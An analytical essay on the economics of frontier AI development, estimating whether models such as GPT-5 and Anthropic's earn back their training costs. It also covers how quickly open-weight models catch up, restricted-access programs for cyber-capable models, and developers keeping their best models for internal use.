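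All the terms in the condition are hard to determine. Ideally, revenue would include only what the developer would lose without the new model. Some customers would have kept paying for the old model, while others would have left for a competitor. Developers don't publish that split, so outside estimates count all revenue during the model's life. Development cost is also unclear because research for one model often helps with the next, and some experiments fail without contributing to any model.

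A model's useful life can end when a competitor releases a better model or the developer replaces its own. It can also end when a much cheaper model becomes good enough for the same work, since the price of a fixed capability falls about 13-fold a year. The end is usually gradual, because some customers stay with an older model for months.

### Each model as its own business

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 interview that a developer's annual accounts make its models look less profitable than they are (Cheeky Pint, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products, model economics*). In his example, a model costs $100 million to train in 2023 and earns $200 million in 2024. During 2024, the company also spends $1 billion training a model that earns $2 billion in 2025, and so on.

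| | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The company's losses grow about tenfold each year, even though the first two models each earn twice what they cost. Amodei compares this to owning one profitable business while founding another that costs ten times as much. On this view, the losses are an investment in the next model.

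The example leaves out the cost of serving customers. With that cost included, a model whose revenue is twice its training cost needs a 50% gross margin to break even. At a 30% margin, the $200 million of revenue would leave $60 million, and the $100 million model would lose $40 million. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei gave a version that includes the cost of serving customers. In it, a model that cost $1 billion to train brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, a gross margin of 75%, so it makes a profit of $2 billion. The company still loses $7 billion that year because it is spending $10 billion on the next model.

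*AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, an essay on the Collison interview, points out two assumptions. Each model has to keep returning about twice its training cost, and customers have to value each improvement enough to sustain that return as the cost rises tenfold. The second assumption is more demanding. By 2025, the company in the example has spent $11.1 billion on training, nine-tenths of it on the newest model. If that model brings in less than $8.9 billion, the three models together lose money, even before counting the cost of serving customers. A record of profitable models therefore gives investors limited protection, because each new model costs more to train than all the earlier ones combined.

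Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, as the example requires. If its 47% growth in the third quarter of 2026 continued for a year, revenue would grow less than fivefold. But training costs across the industry have been growing about 3.5-fold a year, not tenfold, so slower revenue growth can still be enough.

Amodei told Collison that the pattern could end in two ways. Models might become so expensive that nobody can build a larger one, leaving the developer with a very large and profitable business. Or models might stop improving, and the developer would lose what it had spent on its last model and return to its previous size.

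Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, raised a different objection. He said that a developer that stopped training new models would make a profit for about two months, then lose its margins because it no longer had the best model. If he's right, the money spent on the next model is partly a cost of keeping today's customers, and treating that model as a separate business is misleading. Amodei accepts that developers have to keep training new models, but he expects the cost of each one to level off eventually.

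### GPT-5 as a test case

Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5 in January 2026 and revised their figures in March. OpenAI doesn't report revenue for each model, so they counted all of the company's revenue while GPT-5 was its main model, from August 7 to December 11, 2025. On that last date OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which appeared to be built on a different base model.

They estimated revenue from two public figures. OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and was about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. Assuming steady growth between those points, revenue averaged about $1.5 billion a month over GPT-5's four-month period, or $6 billion in total. To estimate the cost of running the models, they took OpenAI's reported inference spending for 2025 and assigned those four months a share in proportion to revenue. This came to about $4 billion, including the cost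 of free users, which left roughly $2 billion of gross profit, a margin near 30%.

This estimate of development cost assumes that work on GPT-5 began after OpenAI released o3 in April. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development between then and August, and GPT-5's gross profit covered about 40% of that. At a gross profit of $500 million a month, the model would have needed about ten months to earn back its development cost, but it had only four months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

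The margin estimate is uncertain, ranging from 25% to 45%, which would mean a payback time of seven to thirteen months. The first version put the margin at 50%, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin*, and the March revision lowered it because of new information on inference costs. Even at 50%, payback would have taken nearly seven months.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which leaked after the revision, show research and development spending of $19.2 billion, compared with the study's estimate of $15 billion. With the study's method, this raises GPT-5's share to about $6.7 billion. The accounts also show a higher gross margin of 43%, which almost offsets the larger development cost and leaves a payback time of just over ten months. But that margin probably excludes the cost of serving free users. With a 30% margin and the larger development cost, GPT-5 would have needed about 15 months.

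The choice of dates probably matters more. Some of the research behind GPT-5 began with earlier reasoning models such as o1, and counting that work would raise the development cost. Some of the $5 billion also helped later models, and excluding that share would lower it. The paper also includes an estimate for a longer period, which includes GPT-5.2 and runs to February 2026. Over that period, gross profit rose to about $4 billion, but development cost rose to more than $7 billion. At OpenAI's margin and revenue at the time, earning the remaining $3 billion would have taken more than four additional months.

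Gross profit is also a generous measure. The study estimates that OpenAI roughly broke even before research costs, after subtracting staff costs for running the products, marketing and administration. It also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. The authors still prefer gross profit as a guide to the long run because marketing costs usually grow more slowly than sales. They add that GPT-5 could have been a good investment despite failing the test, since it attracted customers and helped OpenAI raise money.

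### Whether the margins of late 2026 change the verdict

Anthropic's models probably earn back their development cost. Anthropic spent about 15% of its revenue on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, a gross margin of about 85%. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, an outside analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates a margin of 83% to 89% at the prices Anthropic charges companies that connect their own software to Claude. That estimate depends on guesses about the size of Anthropic's models, but it started from hardware costs instead of the company's accounts, so the agreement is reassuring.

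The 85% margin leaves out the cost of serving free users and the cloud companies' cut, which Anthropic records as marketing. Counting all of its sales and marketing as a cost of serving customers would lower the margin to 62%, but that is too strict because the total also includes ordinary advertising. The table uses 60% for Anthropic, partly to allow for the expensive compute it bought in the third quarter.

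The Anthropic row compares research and development spending in the first half of 2026 with gross profit at the third quarter's pace. OpenAI hasn't published a development budget for 2026, so the table uses four months of the $50 billion a year estimated earlier. That figure is rough, though plausible for a company with adjusted costs of about $21 billion in the third quarter.

| | Development cost | Monthly revenue | Gross margin | Monthly gross profit | Months to pay back |
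|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | $5 billion | $1.5 billion | about 30% | $0.5 billion | 10 |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | $16.7 billion | $3.3 billion | 43% | $1.4 billion | 12 |
| OpenAI with a 70% margin | $16.7 billion | $3.3 billion | 70% | $2.3 billion | 7 |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | $9.7 billion | $5.7 billion | 60% | $3.4 billion | 3 |

OpenAI's position has hardly changed since GPT-5. Its revenue has more than doubled, but its development spending has probably grown even faster. Even with a much better margin, it would need seven months to earn back its development costs. Anthropic would need about three months, or five if all its 2025 development spending, roughly $7 billion by its own projections, were added to the cost.

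Anthropic's best public model also lasts a few months before the company replaces it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and replaced it with Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later. But a small update reuses much of the earlier work, so the underlying research stays useful for longer.

The result for Anthropic could still change. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that the company plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centers open. That would improve its margin, but if the company uses the savings to train larger models, those models will have to earn more to cover their development cost.

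### Half the compute for customers, half for research

How a developer divides its compute helps show when development pays for itself. Suppose a developer rents $100 worth of compute every year, using half to serve customers and half for research. At a gross margin of 50%, the $50 spent on serving customers brings in $100, which pays for all the compute. The developer can then keep training new models indefinitely without new capital, provided it can also cover salaries and other costs.

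This stops working when the developer needs three times as much compute each year. Next year it will rent $300 worth and use $150 of that to serve customers. To match that amount with research this year, as in the steady case, it would have to spend $150 on research now, which is more than its whole compute budget of $100.

If its compute triples each year, a developer can make this year's research compute equal next year's serving compute by using a quarter of its compute for customers and three-quarters for research. But of every $100 it spends on compute, the $25 spent on serving customers brings in only $50 at a 50% margin, so investors have to pay the other $50. To break even, the developer would need a 75% margin. Renting extra cloud capacity for customers would free more of its own compute for research, though usually at a worse margin.

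| Compute compared with the previous year | Share that serves customers | Gross margin needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1/2 | 50% |
| 2 times | 1/3 | 67% |
| 3 times | 1/4 | 75% |
| 4 times | 1/5 | 80% |

These figures help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI report such different results. Josh You estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI, so they would need margins of about 80% and 75%, respectively. Anthropic's reported margin is above its required level, but by a stricter measure its margin is 62%, which is below that level. OpenAI's margin of 43% is far too low. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving Claude customers. This split also roughly fits the figures above.

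The rule that spending on research this year should match spending on serving next year is the weak point, because nothing forces a developer to follow it. Amodei thinks returns from additional research compute fall quickly. He told Patel that raising the research share from 50% to 70% pays for a model only 1.4 times as large, and that the money might do more good spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. A developer that spends less on research needs a lower margin but risks falling behind a competitor that spends more.

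Amodei also argues that profits depend heavily on how well a developer predicts demand, because it has to order compute a year or two ahead. In his example, a company buys $100 billion of compute and expects to use half of it to earn $150 billion, for a profit of $50 billion. If demand is half what it expected, it earns $75 billion and loses $25 billion, but has $75 billion of compute left for research. If demand is higher than expected, it makes more money but has less compute left for research. So a developer can make a profit in a given year simply because it bought too little compute.

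Compute can't keep tripling forever. Amodei expects AI to raise economic growth to 10% or 20% a year, and that rate would eventually limit how fast spending on compute can grow. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. That is slower than tripling, but still very far from the steady case.

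Developers would also find it easier to recover a model's development cost if funding for larger models ran out across the industry at once. No new models would replace the existing ones for some time, so a model that needed ten months to pay for itself might have that long. A single developer can't bring this about, because stopping training while its competitors continue would only shorten the time its own model can earn money.

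### How soon open models catch up

A developer's closed competitors usually need to earn money from their models too. Open-weight models are harder to compete with on price, since any company with suitable hardware can run one without paying for its development. If an open-weight model becomes as capable as a closed one before the closed model has earned back its development cost, the closed model's developer may have to cut its price.

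Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trail closed ones, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on a single scale. For each open model, he counted the days between a public closed model first reaching the same score and the open model's weights becoming public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on November 4, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind on December 1.

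By December 3, the best open score was still Kimi's and was 93 days old. Some earlier releases had similar lags, including 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, so the gap hasn't clearly narrowed. Raschka notes that developers may reach these scores earlier with models they haven't released.

Other measures give longer lags:

| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| Raschka, best open model, December 2026 | 3 months |
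| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks, 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking and computer security, 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, reports the longest lag, on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to published questions, even unintentionally, so public tests may make open models look more capable than they are. The gap also varies by field. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a larger gap in cybersecurity than the four-month average that Epoch AI reports for general capability.

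GPT-5 needed about ten months to earn back its development cost, so by any of these measures an open model would probably have caught up with it first. Anthropic's estimated payback time of three months is close to the shortest lag and much shorter than the others.

Open models can reduce a closed model's profits without taking many of its customers, by forcing its developer to cut prices. A price cut reduces gross profit by a larger percentage than it reduces revenue. Suppose a closed model brings in $3 billion a month and costs $1.2 billion to run, a 60% margin. If its developer has to halve the price and customers use it just as much, revenue falls to $1.5 billion and gross profit falls 83%, from $1.8 billion to $300 million. With an initial margin of 85%, gross profit would fall 59%, so a developer with low running costs has more room to cut prices.

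So far, many customers have kept paying for closed models even though open ones are available. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's main index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but it also found that closed models do better on tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and that the difference matters little on shorter ones. If so, open models threaten revenue from short, routine jobs first.

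The newsletter Interconnects describes much the same division. Once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task falls sharply, but the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation, and that closed developers may pull further ahead elsewhere by training directly on user feedback. This supports the case for frontier development only if new tasks keep appearing and customers will pay well for them. A developer could also protect its lead by withholding its best model, but it would give up some revenue.

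Developers of open models also have to earn back their development costs, which is harder because other companies can sell access to the same models. Z.ai, for example, spent nearly seven times its revenue on development compute in early 2025. Open models may not keep up as training gets more expensive unless wealthy companies or governments keep paying for them. Amazon can afford to subsidize Ergo from its other businesses, so the pressure on prices could last for years even if some smaller developers fail.

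### Few sellers, specialties and switching costs

Companies can compete and still charge more than their costs. Amodei expects the AI industry to settle at three or four companies, as cloud computing has, because a new entrant would need something like $100 billion and a great deal of expertise, and its arrival would lower everyone's profits, including its own. He refers to Cournot's standard economic model, in which a few companies each decide how much to produce and the total determines the price.

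Suppose the most any buyer would pay for a unit of AI work is $100, demand rises steadily as the price falls, and each unit costs $20 to supply. In Cournot's model, a single seller would charge $60. With three equal sellers the price would be $40, a gross margin of 50%, and with ten it would be about $27. Cournot's model suits AI fairly well while compute is scarce, because developers have to order compute long before they know the price they will get for the work. If compute became plentiful, even two sellers with equally good AI models might undercut each other until the price was close to $20.

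An open model would also limit the price. If someone can run one for $25 and get equally good work, three closed developers can't charge $40 for that work, though they can still charge it for work that only their models do well. A 50% margin pays for development only if the developers don't spend more than that margin trying to beat each other.

Patel told Amodei that a developer's margin depends on how much better its model is than the alternative, so it has to keep making progress to keep its profits. He added that research ideas seem to spread between AI companies faster than almost any other technology. Amodei replied that models differ from one another more than cloud services do, even within a field such as coding, so their developers should be able to charge more.

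Sevilla and colleagues also think specialization can lengthen a model's life. A developer known for coding may keep programmers as customers after a competitor's model scores higher on general tests, as long as its model remains better at programming. Anthropic has done well by specializing in coding. But its competitors are also investing heavily in coding, and a developer can lose its lead in a specialty.

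Higher switching costs would help more. Customers can leave easily now, but that could change if models learned continuously from their work. A model that had spent a year learning how an insurer handles unusual claims would be worth more to that insurer than a slightly more capable model without that experience.

With three more months, GPT-5 would have had a useful life of seven months and earned about $3.5 billion in gross profit, still less than the $5 billion it cost to develop. At Anthropic's pace in the autumn of 2026, the same three months would be worth about $10 billion, slightly more than the company spent on research and development in the first half of the year.

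## Selling the strongest models only to selected institutions

A developer with only a few months before competitors catch up might try to earn more by selling its best model to a few institutions at a high price. Offering a model only to selected or vetted organizations is called restricted access. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic decided not to sell it to the public.

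Members of a program called Project Glasswing got the model instead. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. Members were supposed to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar one.

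### Who gets in

At first, Anthropic chose the members itself. In June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The main criterion was how much harm a successful attack on the organization could do, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

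In October, Anthropic moved to an application system with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized mock attacks | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
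| Specialized | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

All applicants must prove their identity and describe their security work. Red Team applicants also need background checks, tightly controlled devices and evidence of expertise, such as professional certificates. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier together with the US government. Members may use the models only on their own systems unless Anthropic separately approves work for clients.

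OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, was broader from the start. A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. In August, the company divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer blocks on security work, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained for that work. By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces. Anthropic's October tiers brought its system much closer to OpenAI's.

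### What restricted customers pay

The table shows the cost at list prices of the earlier coding job, which took 5 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens. The GPT-5.6 prices are from late August.

| Model | Access | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One agent job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Restricted | $25 / $125 | $175 |
| Mythos 5 | Restricted | $10 / $50 | $70 |
| Fable 5 | General | $10 / $50 | $70 |
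| Mythos 5.2 | Restricted | $8 / $40 | $56 |
| Fable 5.2 | General | $8 / $40 | $56 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Restricted | $12.50 / $75 | $92.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | $4 / $20 | $28 |

Mythos Preview was expensive, but later Mythos models have cost the same as their general-release counterparts. In June, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with two levels of safeguards. When someone asks Fable 5 for help with a risky task, an older and less capable model answers instead. Mythos 5 customers could do more security work than Fable 5 customers at the same price per token. The newest pair also have the same list price, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* and *Claude Fable 5.2*.

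OpenAI charges a premium only for its specialized model. Daybreak Blue customers pay the ordinary rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. The same job costs 3.3 times as much with GPT-5.6-Cyber on Daybreak Red. Forkast puts the premium at 2.5-fold because it compares output prices and uses a $30 rate for Sol. OpenAI lists Sol's $20 rate as promotional, so the usual premium may be smaller than 3.3-fold.

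GPT-5.6-Cyber customers are paying for a model with additional training, as well as for permission. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95% of advanced security requests, while Sol carried out 2% even for Daybreak Blue users. But Sol did better in some other tests, including one that required a detailed report on the flaws it found.

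Many customers of restricted models have paid less than list price or nothing. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview. Divided equally among about 50 initial partners, that would be $2 million each, enough for more than 11,000 agent jobs. At Anthropic's 85% margin on paying customers, $100 million of usage would cost about $15 million to serve, though Mythos Preview may have been more expensive to run than other models. Anthropic also donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

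In September, OpenAI made a far larger commitment of $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) prioritizes organizations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. The commitment equals about 5% of OpenAI's revenue over six months at its third-quarter rate. Neither company has published its revenue from restricted models, so it isn't clear whether these sales bring in more than the subsidies cost.

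### Safety or scarce compute

Some observers doubted that safety was Anthropic's main reason for restricting Mythos Preview. On the day of the launch, BEP Research argued that the real constraint was hardware and cited the model's price as evidence. A developer that can't serve everyone would probably charge a high price. Compute was still scarce in June, when Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in most subscription plans for only two weeks and restore it once there was enough capacity.

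Anthropic chose customers for Mythos Preview according to how much harm an attack on them could do, and gave them credits. A developer that was only short of compute could have sold the model to the highest bidders instead. Scarce compute probably explains much of the price, but safety better explains who got access. Anthropic also charged the same for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so it is unlikely to have restricted Mythos 5 to raise its price.

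### How many institutions it would take

Even if restriction began for safety reasons, it might still pay for development. The number of customers needed depends on how much each one pays:

*Institutions needed = development budget ÷ (annual payment per institution × gross margin)*

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent money on research and development at an annual rate of nearly $20 billion. OpenAI's budget for the year may be about $50 billion. The figures in the table are based on a gross margin of 80%, slightly below what Anthropic earns on paying customers, and exclude marketing and administration costs. The last column counts Anthropic's existing customers by their spending on all its products over the year to September.

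| Annual payment per institution | Needed for $20 billion | Needed for $50 billion | Anthropic customers at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 25,000 | 62,500 | more than 1,900 |
| $10 million | 2,500 | 6,250 | about 250 |
| $100 million | 250 | 625 | not published |
| $1 billion | 25 | 63 | a few |

If customers paid $1 million or $10 million each, Anthropic would need at least ten times as many as it now has paying that much. Contracts of more than $1 billion are possible, since its five largest customers paid an average of about $1.7 billion each in the first nine months of 2026. But it would need 25 customers each paying $1 billion a year for the restricted model alone.

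Anthropic's 11,900 large customers spent $26.1 billion over 12 months, which would leave about $21 billion at an 80% margin, just enough to cover its budget. To earn that much from a restricted model, Anthropic would have to admit all of those customers to the restricted program, and each would have to spend as much on that model as it now spends on everything Anthropic sells. If only the roughly 200 Glasswing members paid, each would have to pay $125 million a year to cover the budget.

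Limits on the number of users make such large contracts harder to reach. If all 75 users at a Red Team customer spent $1,500 a month, as the heaviest Claude Enterprise users do, the customer would pay $1.35 million a year. To bring in $100 million, each user would have to spend about $111,000 a month. They could get closer to that by running many agents at once, but few security teams have the budget.

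A restricted program could bring in enough money if it became very large. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will need advanced security models. If 200,000 of them each paid $125,000 a year, they would cover the $20 billion budget. At that size, restricted access would be ordinary business sales with an identity check. Many of these expected customers are also volunteers who couldn't pay anywhere near $125,000 a year.

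### What exclusivity is worth

An institution might pay far more for a model if its competitors couldn't buy it. Suppose ten investment banks want the same trading model. A bank with exclusive access would earn an extra $300 million a year, but if all ten had the model, competition would reduce the gain to $50 million each. The developer could charge one bank up to $300 million or all ten up to $500 million in total, so it would earn more by selling to all of them. An exclusive sale would bring in more only if sharing the model cut each bank's gain to less than $30 million, a drop of more than 90%.

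Trading may sometimes meet that condition, but defending software usually doesn't. When a bank fixes a flaw in its payment system, the repair is just as useful if other banks have fixed theirs, and may be more useful because banks depend on one another's systems. So although computer security has been the main reason for restricting models, defenders usually have little reason to pay extra for exclusive access. An attacker would gain much more from it, but vetting programs try to exclude attackers.

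Competition from other developers also reduces the premium. If a similar model goes on general sale after four months, the bank earns an extra $100 million from exclusive access instead of $300 million. If it expected this, it would pay no more than $100 million for the exclusive contract. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

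OpenAI was one of the developers catching up. In August it said it was delaying GPT-6 Astra because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). It later put the model on general sale at the same price Anthropic had set for Fable 5 in June (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). In November it added a restricted model, GPT‑6 Cyber (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*).

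A developer's own cheaper models can also reduce the premium on its restricted ones. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored higher than the restricted Mythos 5.1 on two measures of computer security and one of protein design. Mythos 5.2 is better still, but verified customers can use Opus 5.5 with fewer safeguards for half the price. The list price of Mythos models fell 68% from Mythos Preview in April to Mythos 5.2 in November. Lower running costs may explain some of that drop, but it is hard to base a development budget on a premium that shrinks so quickly.

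### Governments as buyers and gatekeepers

Governments have often paid less than companies so far, even though their money and urgent security needs might make them seem like the best customers for restricted models. Under an agreement that runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028, OpenAI waives its usual monthly license fee of $15 per user for US federal, state, local and tribal governments and halves their usage costs. Verified government bodies also get Daybreak Blue at half price.

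Defense contracts can be larger. In July 2025, the US Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even if each contract paid the full $200 million in one year, a developer with an 80% margin would need 125 of them to cover a $20 billion budget.

These contracts can also lead to disputes over how the military uses a model. In early 2026, the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to defense contractors. By April, Anthropic was discussing Mythos Preview's hacking abilities with US officials.

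In mid-June, soon after Fable 5 went on sale, the government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that people could get around the models' safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported on June 27. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, according to a later Fortune (2026) article. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it even applied to Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone.

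On June 26, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers, but Fable 5 stayed unavailable. For a few days, the government decided which institutions could use Anthropic's best model. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and closer cooperation, according to MeriTalk. Sobhan reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

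The suspension lasted two to three weeks, about a fifth of the 12 weeks Anthropic had to sell Fable 5 as its best public model. Such interruptions are hard for investors to predict, and a developer that needs several months to earn back its costs can't easily afford them.

### Misuse and unequal access

The main argument for restricted access is that the same request can help either a defender or an attacker. A security engineer may need to confirm that a flaw is dangerous before fixing it, and a criminal could ask for the same test to break in. Often nothing in the request distinguishes the two, so checking who is asking helps. Restriction also gives defenders a head start. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. If open-weight models are still six or seven months behind in computer security, defenders have about that long to act before anyone can download a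 similar model.

The head start helps only if people fix the flaws the model finds. Anthropic says the slow part is now checking, reporting and fixing them. A joint report by three security organizations, cited by CyberScoop, warned that attackers using AI would probably overwhelm many organizations in the near term. Vetting also can't stop another developer from releasing an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. These are good reasons to help defenders make repairs sooner, but they don't justify giving attackers access to Mythos Preview in April.

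Critics also object that restriction favors institutions that are already rich or powerful, as Tanya Verma argues in the April 2026 essay *The Closing of the Frontier*. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the world's largest companies and received credits to use the model. A small firm competing with one of them could not buy the same help. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Large organizations also have an advantage with the paperwork because they often already have the certificates and security staff. For institutions outside the United States, access to the most sensitive tier also depends on a review involving a foreign government.

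Developers have answered some of these complaints. OpenAI directs much of its $1 billion commitment to defenders with little money. Anthropic now lets individuals on an ordinary paid plan apply for Defense access and has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. It has also added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests repairs. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), customers see the results but can't give the model other instructions. They pay the standard rate for the tokens a scan uses.

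Most people also lose little by using Fable 5 instead of Mythos 5. At launch, Anthropic said its safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions and that Fable 5 otherwise performed essentially as well as Mythos 5. Biologists and chemists lost more, because Fable 5 initially passed most of their requests to an older model. Anthropic has since reduced the number of harmless biology requests it blocks, and biologists can apply for fuller access. But the company can withdraw security access at its discretion, so a small laboratory or firm that depends on a restricted model has little protection.

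Unequal access would matter more if vetting spread to work in which customers compete directly. A hospital loses nothing when another hospital secures its computers, but a law firm without access to a model could lose cases and clients to a firm that has it. OpenAI already requires approval for Astra for Law, a version of its model for legal work.

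## When developers keep their best models for their own use

A developer could keep its best model and open its own law firm instead of deciding which law firms can buy the model. This would be a form of internal use, in which a developer uses its models for research or to run businesses rather than selling access to them. A company that buys AI expects to earn more from the model's work than it pays for access. A developer that did the work itself could keep all of those earnings.

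A developer can sell a model and use it internally at the same time, because some copies can answer customers while others help with research. But a chip that is serving a customer can't also run an experiment, so the developer has to decide how to divide its compute. It also has to decide, separately, whether to let anyone else use its best model.

When compute is scarce, other uses of it must be very valuable to justify giving up revenue from customers. At the earlier estimates of Anthropic's gross margin, 60% to 85%, each $1 million spent on serving customers brings in $2.5 million to $6.7 million in revenue.

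| Use of $1 million of compute | What the developer gets | When it pays best |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $2.5 million to $6.7 million, almost at once | Customers want more work than the developer can supply |
| Speeding up research | A better or earlier model, months later | Competitors can't quickly match the improvement |
| Running its own business | All of the business's profit, perhaps years later | The developer knows the industry and has an advantage others lack |

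Suppose a new model would add $1 billion a month to gross profit, so research that brings its release forward by one month is worth $1 billion. Suppose also that customers would pay $6.7 million for the work that $1 million of compute can do. The developer then gains more from using compute for the research than from serving customers with it only if the research needs less than about $150 million of compute.

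Refusing to sell the model at all has to pass a separate test:

*Gain from keeping a model back = extra profit from being its only user − profit lost on sales*

A developer often gains little from being the only user of its model, because its programmers can work just as quickly with a model that is also on sale. Exclusive use does benefit the developer when customers would use the model to compete with it, or when an opportunity is worth less once others can see it.

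### How the best choice depends on the lead

In *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a July 2026 essay in Big Technology, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz thinks that if one or two developers are far ahead, they should sell access to their models at a high markup. If several are roughly tied, he thinks competition will push down the price of access, so they should sell products built on their models instead.

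Kantrowitz thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are between these cases, with a narrow lead over competitors that include Chinese open-weight developers, Google, Meta and SpaceX. With so many competitors, developers will probably compete on products anyway. A developer with a narrow lead might do best to stop selling its newest model and use it to build products that competitors can't build with older models. Customers would still benefit from the model, but only through those products. Customers already get the benefit of Mythos 5 this way through Claude Security, although Anthropic also sells vetted customers direct access to the model.

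This strategy is risky for a developer with a narrow lead. If a developer is nine months ahead of its competitors and keeps each new model to itself for four months, the model it sells is still five months ahead. If its lead is only two months, the same delay means it sells a model that is two months behind, and many of its customers can leave with little notice.

In a debate over whether the West should have a single project to build advanced AI, one side expected a developer with a long lead to sell its models, because its monopoly would let it charge so much for them. The other side replied that the developer could charge high prices for weaker models and keep the strongest to extend its lead. The first side largely accepted this, but pointed out that the developer would still give up money by not selling its best model. It would hold that model back only if its own use of the model were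 worth more than the lost sales.

This suggests almost the opposite of Kantrowitz's advice. A developer can most easily keep its newest model to itself when it has a long lead, because no competitor can yet match its older one. A developer with a narrow lead would need new products good enough to make up for the customers it loses to a better model elsewhere.

### Why a shared advantage can be worth less

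Developers have an unusually good reason to keep a model to themselves when they can use it for trading. Suppose a model reads company reports so well that it often spots a share selling for $100 that is worth $104. If only one firm has the model, it can buy slowly and pay close to $100. If a second firm has the same model, both hurry to buy and the price reaches $104 sooner. The two firms then split a smaller profit, because more of the gain goes to the people who sell them the shares.

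The figures in this table are invented:

| Firms using the model | Total trading profit per year | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $60 million | $30 million |
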